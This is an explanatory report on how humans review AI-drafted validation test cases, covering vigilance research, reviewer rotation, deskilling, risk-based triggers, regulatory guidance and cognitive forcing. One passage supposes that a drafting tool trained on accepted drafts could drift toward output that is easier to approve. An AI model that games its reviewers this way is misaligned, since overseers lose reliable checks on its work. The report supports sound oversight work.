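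Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the order in which two readers examine mammograms affects breast cancer detection. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and tire, the women at the end get two inattentive readers. If one reader starts from the other end, every woman should have at least one reader who is still fairly fresh.

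The researchers randomly assigned batches covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Even its upper end, one extra cancer per 2,500 women, is below the one per 2,000 the researchers had expected from earlier data.

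Changing the order made no difference even in the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second. In most centres the second reader could see that decision, which could have made the change fail for reasons unrelated to attention. Individual readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer at the fortieth position in a batch as at the first, but the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

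A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the sessions may have been too short for a decline to appear. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same trial's data to follow readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They also counted cancers found within three years of a clear result. The share of cancers detected did not fall. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the recall rate dropped from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman from 74 to 55 seconds.

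This part of the research is observational, since readers chose how long to work. However, the pattern was the same within sessions of any given length and when readers went through the batch in reverse order, so neither differences between readers nor easier cases at the end of the batch explain it.

In signal detection terms, the readers' d′ stayed about the same while their criterion rose, so they needed stronger signs before they recalled someone. Whether that counts as a vigilance decrement depends on the definition. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) includes a rise in specificity, meaning fewer false alarms, in its definition.

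### Why the laboratory and the clinic disagree

The most convincing explanation is that the tasks differ. A blip on a radar screen or a jump of a clock hand is gone if the observer looks away for a second, but a tumour on a mammogram stays visible for as long as the reader wants to look. Mammography readers also decide when to take a break. In a laboratory, the experimenter usually controls both the viewing time and the breaks.

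Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 baggage screeners that supports this. One group worked the usual 20 minutes at a time, and the other could work for up to 60 minutes and stop whenever they liked. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. Detection declined over time only when the bags came quickly. The study was small, but its task is closer to the work that the European 20-minute rule regulates than watching a clock hand in an experiment is.

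Motivation may also matter, because laboratory volunteers know that nobody will die if they miss a signal. Experience may matter too, since mammogram readers in England examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, take an annual test and review the cancers that their centre missed.

A rise in the criterion means a reader has become more reluctant to recall women, which should eventually lead to more missed cancers. English readers may have been able to become stricter without missing more, because only about one in five women they recalled had cancer, so the recalls they dropped late in a session may have been mostly the weakest ones. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists became stricter in the same way over their first 100 cases. Their false alarms fell by 19%, and the number of cancers they detected fell by 5%.

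Reviewing validation output is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen, because the test case stays on the screen and reviewers set their own pace unless they have to meet a release date. A compulsory break every 20 minutes is therefore hard to justify, and a growing backlog is more worrying than a long but unhurried session.

But a rising criterion may reduce detection more in validation review than it did in English screening. In the earlier example of 200 test cases, the bell-curve model predicts that the reviewer's detection rate would fall from 60% to about 54% if false alarms fell by 30% during a session, as the English recall rate did. This may be too pessimistic, because the model would also have predicted some loss in English screening, where none appeared. Unlike the radiologists, though, the reviewer rarely hears about misses, so the criterion could rise further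 without the reviewer noticing.

In breast screening, breaks partly reverse the fall in recall rates over a working day. Rates were about 5% at the start of the day and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. The extra recalls after breaks led to more false alarms but no more cancers found. A company for which a missed error is much worse than a false alarm might accept more false alarms if breaks also helped reviewers catch even a few more errors, but nobody has shown that they do.

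### Changing tasks within a day

"Rotation" can mean changing tasks during the day, having different people take turns reviewing a system, or having reviewers sometimes go back to writing documents by hand. These changes address different problems, and the evidence for one mostly doesn't apply to the others.

Changing tasks has the best experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. After 40 minutes, all groups were catching few of the routine's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had not taken over.

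In validation, a reviewer who has spent an hour on AI drafts could write the next test case unaided and then return to reviewing. If the test case belongs to the same system, the reviewer keeps most of the context. Switching to another system's documents or to email would also be a break, but the experiment tested having people do the tool's job themselves. It is unknown whether ten minutes of manual work has the same effect on someone who reviews documents at their own pace.

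### Changing who reviews a system

When the vendor of a laboratory system issues a new release, the company using it updates its test cases and reuses most of them. An audit-trail test that checks too little can therefore pass through review repeatedly, and a permanent reviewer who doesn't see the problem may approve it every time.

Suppose that the error recurs in four releases and that the company has four reviewers. One of them, who perhaps has an unusually favourable attitude to AI, would catch the error 5% of the time, and the other three would each catch it 50% of the time. If the company picks one at random and keeps that person for all four releases, the chance of catching the error at least once is

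¼ × (1 − 0.95⁴) + ¾ × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 75%.

If each of the four reviews one release, it is

1 − 0.95 × 0.5³ ≈ 88%.

Rotation doesn't improve the average detection rate, which is about 39% per release either way, but it removes the one-in-four risk that the weakest reviewer gets all four chances to catch the error. It has no such benefit when the reviewers are equally good at catching the error. If each of the four had a 5% chance per release, both arrangements would catch it about 19% of the time over four releases.

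The calculation assumes that a permanent reviewer gets a fresh 50% chance of catching the error with each release. In practice, someone who has approved a test once will probably approve it again, because they still hold the same view of it or skip what they checked last time. In the extreme case where a reviewer who misses the error once always misses it, permanent assignment catches it only 39% of the time, while rotation still catches it 88% of the time. Avoiding these repeated misses may be the best reason to rotate reviewers.

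The drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer doesn't know which functions failed last year or how the laboratory actually uses the system. If unfamiliarity lowered everyone's detection rate by about 28%, so that the three better reviewers caught the error 36% of the time instead of 50%, rotation would do no better than the 75% from permanent assignment. With a larger drop, rotation would do worse than permanent assignment.

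Evidence from code review suggests that familiarity helps reviewers. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) analysed about 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft. Reviewers who had already changed or reviewed a file made useful comments about it more often than newcomers did. However, a useful comment need not identify a defect, and a program classified the comments, so the result can't be put directly into the calculation above.

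Financial auditing has the longest experience with compulsory rotation. In the US, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, partly because long relationships may make auditors less critical. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies and found more audit adjustments, which are corrections the auditor gets the company to make, in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. It seems that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed, and that departing partners are more careful because they expect a successor to check their work. But Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found lower reporting quality in the US during a new partner's first two years, as one would expect if knowing the company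 helps auditors catch errors.

Clients pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to become lenient that most validation reviewers lack. The case for rotating validation reviewers therefore depends more on differences between reviewers than on loyalty to a system's owner. For systems with frequent releases, changing the reviewer every release or two seems reasonable if the previous one stays available for questions. When a system changes once every three years, the old reviewer has probably forgotten much of the context, so rotation loses less of it. A complicated system that only one person understands is a poor candidate for rotation until someone else has learned it.

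### Does reviewing AI output erode the skill to review it?

Even a well-rotated team could lose the ability to judge test cases if nobody on it writes them any more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who leave a task to a machine less often look for evidence, weigh alternatives and learn how the work fits together, so they become worse at judging the machine's output. They then intervene less, which gives them even less practice. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, but its reasoning also applies to drafting tools.

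As a system does more by itself, its operators become less prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

Much of the newer evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is not about a gradual loss of reviewing skill. One study found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't test their ability to find errors. In another, experienced developers trusted an AI agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts are risky, but the developers may have used them from the first day. The paper also relies on personal accounts from users who found supervising AI tedious.

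Their strongest evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. Sánchez reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations and had no control group, so a change in patients or ordinary variation over time could explain some of the drop.

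A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after the researchers took it away. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors.

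In the same analysis, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure, after adjustment for several factors, was 0.69. A loss that large therefore seems unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one remains possible. The studies also measured different kinds of growth, and many of the Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations. Together they don't settle whether detection falls after a period of AI use, and neither involved people whose job was to check documents produced by AI.

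Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that supervising a system that acts is harder than judging a search result, and that AI is changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point applies less to validation, because the reviewer judges a finished document. They also warn of a feedback loop. If a vendor trains its tool on the drafts that reviewers accept, drafts approved by tired reviewers become examples of good work, and the tool may come to produce drafts that are easier to approve.

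### Why better tools can leave weaker reviewers

Skills could decline even in a company that sees the problem coming. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In validation, the checker might be a traceability agent that flags requirements without an adequate test. Their model adds up the evidence from three sources:

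d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker.

In one simulated organisation, the three values are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. Staff who raise false alarms on 5% of sound items catch 91% of errors with the checker (d′ = √8.96, or about 3.0) and 50% without it (d′ = √2.71, or about 1.6).

Practice costs time, and skill fades without it. The better the checker is, the fewer additional errors each unit of skill catches while the checker works, so the organisation saves money by practising less. Gan and Gan compare three organisations that each minimise their total costs, including the full cost of missed errors:

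| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with assumed costs, and the organisation with the best checker is still better off overall. Its weakness shows only when the checker fails. In validation, the checker could fail without an outage, for example when it is used on a type of system it handles badly, and retraining won't start unless someone notices.

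If skill fades by 10% per period and retraining takes four periods to have an effect, staff need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum, because 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37.

### Returning to manual work

The law therefore requires recent practice in some professions. US airline pilots may fly passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. Those who don't must spend 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual approach better than total experience did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a long career does not replace recent practice.

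Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A validation reviewer could write one set of test cases by hand each quarter, preferably for high-risk requirements. Judging by the time the AI tool saved in Amin's pilot, each set might take about four extra hours.

Writing tests may not be enough to maintain the skill of finding faults in tests written by others. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with one type of failure did not protect students from another. Reviewers should therefore also check some drafts without seeing the traceability agent's verdict on coverage. Gan and Gan suggest basing the amount of such practice on how many errors people catch unaided, because counting hours would not show whether the practice works. They also suggest that anyone who falls below the minimum return under supervision,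 as reactor operators do.

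## Which outputs should trigger a closer review?

A workload cap sets how many hours a company has for review, but not which documents to spend them on. Henrichmann proposes choosing the documents with risk-based triggers, "so that attention goes where it changes something". A laboratory with 200 AI-drafted test cases would then read some of them much more closely than others. Whether it finds more errors this way depends on how well the triggers identify the test cases that need closer review. With poor triggers, it would find fewer errors than with none.

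### Harm, likelihood and chance

A trigger can select a test case because an error in it would do a lot of harm. The laboratory's risk assessment already ranks the system's functions by potential harm. But the tool does not necessarily write worse tests for the higher-ranked functions, so the flagged test cases may be no more likely than the others to contain errors.

Other triggers depend on how likely an error is. If a trial run shows that the tool often writes thin tests for one-line requirements, the company can flag every test written for such a requirement. In the earlier example, these tests made up 15% of the package and contained 60% of its errors.

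Using an AI tool in a setting it wasn't trained on is another warning sign. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had no deviations rated high-risk. The tool had been trained on a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a description lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

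A sound test can become inadequate when the requirement it covers changes. Traceability agents can list the requirements that someone changed without updating the tests, and that list can trigger a closer review of those tests. When the drafting tool has a new version, the old error patterns may no longer apply to any of its output, so the company should closely review a larger share of that output until it knows what mistakes the new version makes.

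A company can also flag drafts for closer review when the tool reports low confidence, as Amin's pilot did, or when two tools disagree. Comparing tools helps only when they make different mistakes. If a requirement with too little detail leads both tools to write tests that check too little, the comparison will not flag the draft.

Henrichmann's distinction between derivations and conclusions helps reviewers divide the work within a document, but not choose which documents to review more closely. Every test case contains the conclusion that it adequately tests its requirement, so a rule that flagged all conclusions would flag all 200.

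Random selection chooses outputs without regard to how likely or harmful an error would be. It finds few errors for the time it takes, but it is the only trigger whose results generalize to outputs that nobody flagged.

Using all of these triggers at once, as companies will be tempted to do, can make closer review the norm. If five triggers each independently flag 20% of the package, together they flag about 67% of it. Ranking test cases by how many triggers they set off and how critical the function is would keep the flagged group small.

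### What the guidance recommends

Regulators broadly agree that effort should increase with risk. Their guidance mostly covers how thoroughly to test software, so a company has to work out for itself how to apply that principle when reviewing an AI's drafts.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is final but not binding, and it covers software for making medical devices, not drugs. FDA issued it on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from September 2025. Under this guidance, a software function poses a high process risk if its failure "may result in a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". FDA suggests more rigour for these functions, such as scripted tests with step-by-step instructions. For other functions, testers can often work without a script, and the records can be shorter.

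In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer uses company planning software to order materials and deliver them to production. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because that check should keep a mix-up from reaching the product. The risk is high if the software does the check as well.

This reasoning is sensible for a labeled drum of material, but it can become circular for AI drafts. A company could rate its drafting tool as low-risk because a person reviews the output, and then let that person review it lightly because the tool is low-risk. FDA also notes that software supporting production indirectly, including test automation tools, often carries less risk. A drafting tool probably belongs in that group, but the function whose test it drafts may not. The depth of the review should therefore depend on the function under test.

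GAMP 5, now in its second edition, is voluntary industry guidance that FDA lists as a further resource on testing and validation. Henrichmann describes its idea of critical thinking as scaling effort to risk and justifying what one does, instead of following a template because it exists. Spending six minutes on each of the 200 test cases because the procedure has always called for it would not meet that standard.

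The EU's text, *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, is still a draft. It would add guidance on AI to the EU's manufacturing-practice guidelines. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on it in 2025 and received about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of 2026. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described it as a work in progress.

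Under the draft, companies would scale their work on an AI model to the risk to patients, product quality and data integrity. A model that classifies data might label an outcome "undecided" when its confidence is very low, which would in effect flag it for closer review. Under the draft, large language models should not be used in critical applications, those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff should always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable. Drafting test cases is probably non-critical because it affects the product only indirectly, but the draft doesn't address this.

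The exclusion of generative AI may be dropped. After many comments favoured allowing it, EMA held a workshop on the question in the summer (EMA, 2026). In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), EMA's Cuddy said that the drafting group would have to decide whether to consider a model's impact on the product instead of whether its output is deterministic.

A company can use triggers to decide how deeply to review each output, but it would be taking a regulatory risk if it used them to skip reviews altogether. PIC/S says that a company that has tested a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance "like any other manual process". Depending on how critical the process is, the company may have to review every output. FDA's instructions to Purolea also required a person to clear every AI output.

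### Twenty hours for 200 test cases

Suppose the laboratory has 20 hours to review its 200 test cases, 10 of which are faulty. Lijo's search formula gives the chance of finding an error after *V* minutes as 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). With κ = 8.66 minutes, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each test case finds 5 of the 10 errors.

Now suppose that a trigger flags 40 test cases. The reviewer spends 18 minutes on each of those and 3 minutes on each of the other 160, which again takes 20 hours. The chance of finding an error is 87.5% in a flagged test case and 29.3% in an unflagged one. If the flagged cases hold 6 of the errors, the reviewer finds

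6 × 0.875 + 4 × 0.293 ≈ 6.4.

If they hold only 2, which is what a random choice of 40 would give on average, the reviewer finds

2 × 0.875 + 8 × 0.293 ≈ 4.1.

A trigger no better than chance thus loses almost one error compared with treating every test case equally. The reason is that each extra minute on the same document finds less than the one before, so the long reviews gain less than the short ones lose. If *h* is the share of errors in the flagged fifth, the trigger pays only if

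0.875 × *h* + 0.293 × (1 − *h*) > 0.5,

which means that *h* must exceed about 36%.

That threshold belongs to this particular split. A company that trusts its trigger less can divide the time less sharply:

| Errors among the 40 flagged cases | 6 minutes on every case | 10 minutes on flagged, 5 on the rest | 18 minutes on flagged, 3 on the rest | 30 minutes on flagged, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
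| 2 of 10 | 5.0 found | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 of 10 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 of 10 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The 10-and-5 split breaks even when only 25% of the errors fall in the flagged fifth, while skipping the unflagged cases requires 52%. The 10-and-5 split also loses very little if the trigger is useless. Even when the trigger flags 6 of the 10 errors, skipping the unflagged cases finds fewer errors than the 18-and-3 split. The company should probably start a new trigger with a mild split and make it more uneven once it has evidence that the trigger works.

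Triggers based on harm need a different calculation, because they can be worthwhile even if they find fewer errors. Suppose the 40 flagged cases cover the most serious functions and contain just 2 errors, but each would do three times as much harm as an error elsewhere. If an error elsewhere counts as one unit of harm, the package contains 2 × 3 + 8 = 14 units. Equal treatment prevents 7 units. The 18-and-3 split finds only 4.1 errors but prevents about 7.6 units. It prevents more harm than equal treatment whenever an error in a flagged case is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as one elsewhere.

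More time alone would not expose the audit-trail error, so a closer review of flagged cases also needs something the quick review lacks, such as the risk assessment or a reviewer who knows how analysts use the system.

### Mammograms sorted by an AI score

The randomised Swedish trial MASAI, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, also tested a trigger for closer review. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, software scored every examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to just one. At that rate, 100 women need about 110 readings instead of 200, which explains almost all of the 44% reduction in work.

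A trigger for closer review can look good if nobody counts the errors it misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many women in this trial had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round was due. These are roughly the cancers that screening missed, although some could not have been seen at the time. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely, which is within the researchers' preset limit of 20%, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

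Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. The gain in detection may be less valuable than it looks, because the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women detected at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. On these averages, most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced before the next round. Some would have surfaced later and some perhaps never. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

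For validation, the most important limit is that a radiologist still read every low-scoring examination in full. MASAI supports dropping a second reader for these examinations, but it provides no evidence that a quick look would be enough, let alone that they could go unread. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much the sorting contributed by itself. Developers can train such software on images from women whose later diagnoses they know, but few companies, if any, have a large collection of test cases that they know to be inadequate.

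The score was also much better at finding cancers that radiologists had caught at screening than at finding interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of such software, apparently the one used in MASAI, with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the screening cancers but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. With version 2.1, the shares were 93.5% and 44.5%.

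If the top score covers about a tenth of examinations, 45% is still far better than chance. But the trigger mostly flagged cancers that radiologists were finding anyway, and the upgrade improved its performance only on those. A company that judges its trigger by the errors its reviewers have corrected will get a figure equivalent to the 87% rather than the 45%.

### A traffic light from three other models

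MASAI's score changed how many people looked at an examination, but a trigger can also change how a reviewer examines it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

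The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points on each.

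This is the most direct evidence that ratings from other AI models can help professionals with AI output that contains errors. It comes from a single small trial, and the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The physicians also received two cues at once, so the traffic light may account for only part of the gain.

An average score can't show what physicians did when the light was green beside a wrong recommendation. That case matters most for a trigger, because a false "safe" signal could make a reviewer less careful than no signal at all. Other models may also notice planted errors more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, because similar models may make those mistakes too. Finally, the physicians did not have to take time from some cases to spend on others, so the trial doesn't test the trade-off in the 20-hour example.

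### Food-aid payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) does examine that trade-off, but only in a simulation. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. States can have experienced staff check cases before payment, but don't have enough of them to check every case.

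The simulation compares two triggers. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong, and reviewers then search selected parts of the case, such as earned income. In AI-based review, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. In a combined approach, reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search cases without flags.

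Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk-based review brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined approach and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those, which makes about 7.7 corrections an hour. Searching part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so a reviewer could fix at most three parts an hour on average, even if every part contained an error. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions, and the combined approach remained cheaper in most places. But the simulation didn't use a language model. It created the "flags" by taking errors that auditors had already found, dropping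 some at random, and adding false ones. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that it is still unknown whether AI can find such errors reliably in real case files.

The simulation is more informative about which errors a document-based trigger would miss. If an applicant never mentions a job, nothing in the file reveals the missing income, so the simulated AI never flags it. Massachusetts was still above the threshold after AI flags alone had caught every error the AI could detect. AI flags alone could bring between 14 and all 27 of the jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which errors Chohlas-Wood assumed AI could detect.

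The audit-trail error resembles the undisclosed job. If the requirement never mentions immutability, a tool that only compares the requirement with the test will find no discrepancy. A trigger based on how serious the function is would still send the test to a reviewer, so the two kinds of trigger are worth combining.

Flags can also narrow a reviewer's attention within a case. Reviewers in the combined approach checked only the flagged discrepancy, not the rest of that household's case. This was one reason the District of Columbia removed 55% of its error dollars, short of its 57% target. A reviewer who sees a warning about step 4 of a test case may likewise correct step 4 and approve the rest.

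### Errors outside the flagged group

The main objection to triggers is that once a company relies on one, people may stop examining the outputs it doesn't flag, and then nobody learns what it misses. This can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy.

In the example with 6 errors among 40 flagged cases, 15% of flagged cases contain errors, compared with 2.5% of the others. The ideal reviewer from the signal detection model, with a d′ of 1.5 and equal weight on misses and false alarms, catches 11% of errors without a trigger. When told which cases are flagged, the reviewer catches 34% of the errors in those cases and under 5% of the errors in the rest. The trigger roughly doubles the total number of errors caught, but it makes errors in unflagged cases more likely to be missed.

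Experiments support this. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, most of the students who had only heard about silent failures missed the fault when no alarm came. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, though this comes from a weaker study than MASAI. At the company with the packaging site, the tool similarly underrated some deviations. If the company had used the tool's ratings to decide which deviations to examine closely, it would have sent those to the quickest review.

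The company's records can hide the problem, because reviewers find more errors where they look harder. With the 18-and-3 split and 6 errors in the flagged group, 82% of the errors found come from flagged cases, although only 60% of the errors are there. If the trigger is worthless and the flagged group holds just 2 errors, 43% of the errors found still come from that group. A manager who compared that 43% with the 36% threshold would conclude that the trigger was helping, when it was causing reviewers to miss almost one more error per package.

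The usual reply is to draw a random sample from the unflagged group and review it as closely as the flagged cases. The laboratory could pick 10 of the 160 unflagged cases, spend 18 minutes on each, and cut the time for each of the other 150 from three minutes to two. Total review time would still be 20 hours. If the trigger works as intended, the reviewer would find slightly fewer errors, about 6.2 instead of 6.4.

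The laboratory can learn almost nothing from one package, because the 10 sampled cases will usually contain no errors. After 20 similar packages, it has closely reviewed 800 flagged cases and 200 of the 3,200 unflagged ones. Suppose it has found 105 errors in the flagged cases and 8 in the sample. The sample is one sixteenth of the unflagged group, so the same review of the whole group would have found about 128. The flagged cases therefore hold about 105/(105 + 128), or 45%, of the errors that a close review can find. That is above 36% but well below the 60% the laboratory had hoped for, which suggests a milder split. With only 8 errors in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 65%, so the laboratory should keep sampling.

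Reviewers should not know which cases are in the sample. If they can tell, they may look less carefully because they expect few errors, or more carefully than they do at flagged cases because they treat the sample as a test of themselves. Either would distort the comparison. The sample should also include every site and type of system, because a small company-wide sample could miss a blind spot like the packaging site's. Comparing how often the trigger fires at each site takes little extra work, and such a comparison exposed the fault in the deviation tool.

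A sample can only reveal errors that the closer review can find. If reviewers don't know what an audit trail should record, they will pass the thin test in both groups, and the trigger will look better than it is. SNAP's auditors avoid this problem by looking beyond the case file. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and the auditors interview the participants again and collect new information about their circumstances, which is how they find undisclosed jobs. A laboratory could do something similar for a few sampled test cases by having someone log in to the system, change a result as an administrator and check what the audit trail recorded.

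## Can the approval step make reviewers engage with the evidence?

A trigger can reserve 18 minutes for the audit-trail test, but a reviewer can spend all of them reading the draft and agreeing with it. Clicking "approve" is just as easy whether the reviewer has studied the evidence or never opened it. Henrichmann wants companies to build cognitive forcing into this step, so that approval requires some thought.

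The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before making a diagnosis, and follow rules that require them to rule out an alternative first. Even there, the results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

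### Five designs

Applied to the audit-trail test, the main designs would work like this:

| Design | What the reviewer has to do | How to satisfy it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | List what a good test must check before seeing the AI's draft | Write "the log exists", copied from the requirement |
| Written reason | Explain why the test is adequate before approving it | Paste last week's sentence, or ask a chatbot for one |
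| Pointing to evidence | Name the step or screenshot that supports each claim | Name any step that mentions the audit trail |
| Question about the case | Say which step would fail if an administrator switched off the log | Pick the option that looks most likely |
| Enforced delay | Wait before the draft appears or the button works | Answer email |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants working with AI, warns that compulsory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality or strengthen a mistaken first view. Answering before reading the draft can also strengthen a mistaken view. A reviewer who lists only "the log exists" and then reads a draft that checks exactly that may feel more confident than before.

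### The first test with AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to reduce people's reliance on AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. In a quarter of cases, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

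Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

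Across all the meals, forcing made no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56%. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%, though this is a rough estimate. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong, a drop of that size would have outweighed the gain, and a company that counted correct decisions would have concluded that forcing made its staff less accurate. In validation, forcing could still be worthwhile because a missed error usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

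Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for the designs that showed the suggestion immediately. They liked the forcing designs slightly less, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a company chooses the approval form its reviewers prefer, they may therefore catch fewer errors.

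Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Forcing helped high and low scorers about equally to find the ingredient the AI had missed. But only the high scorers got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

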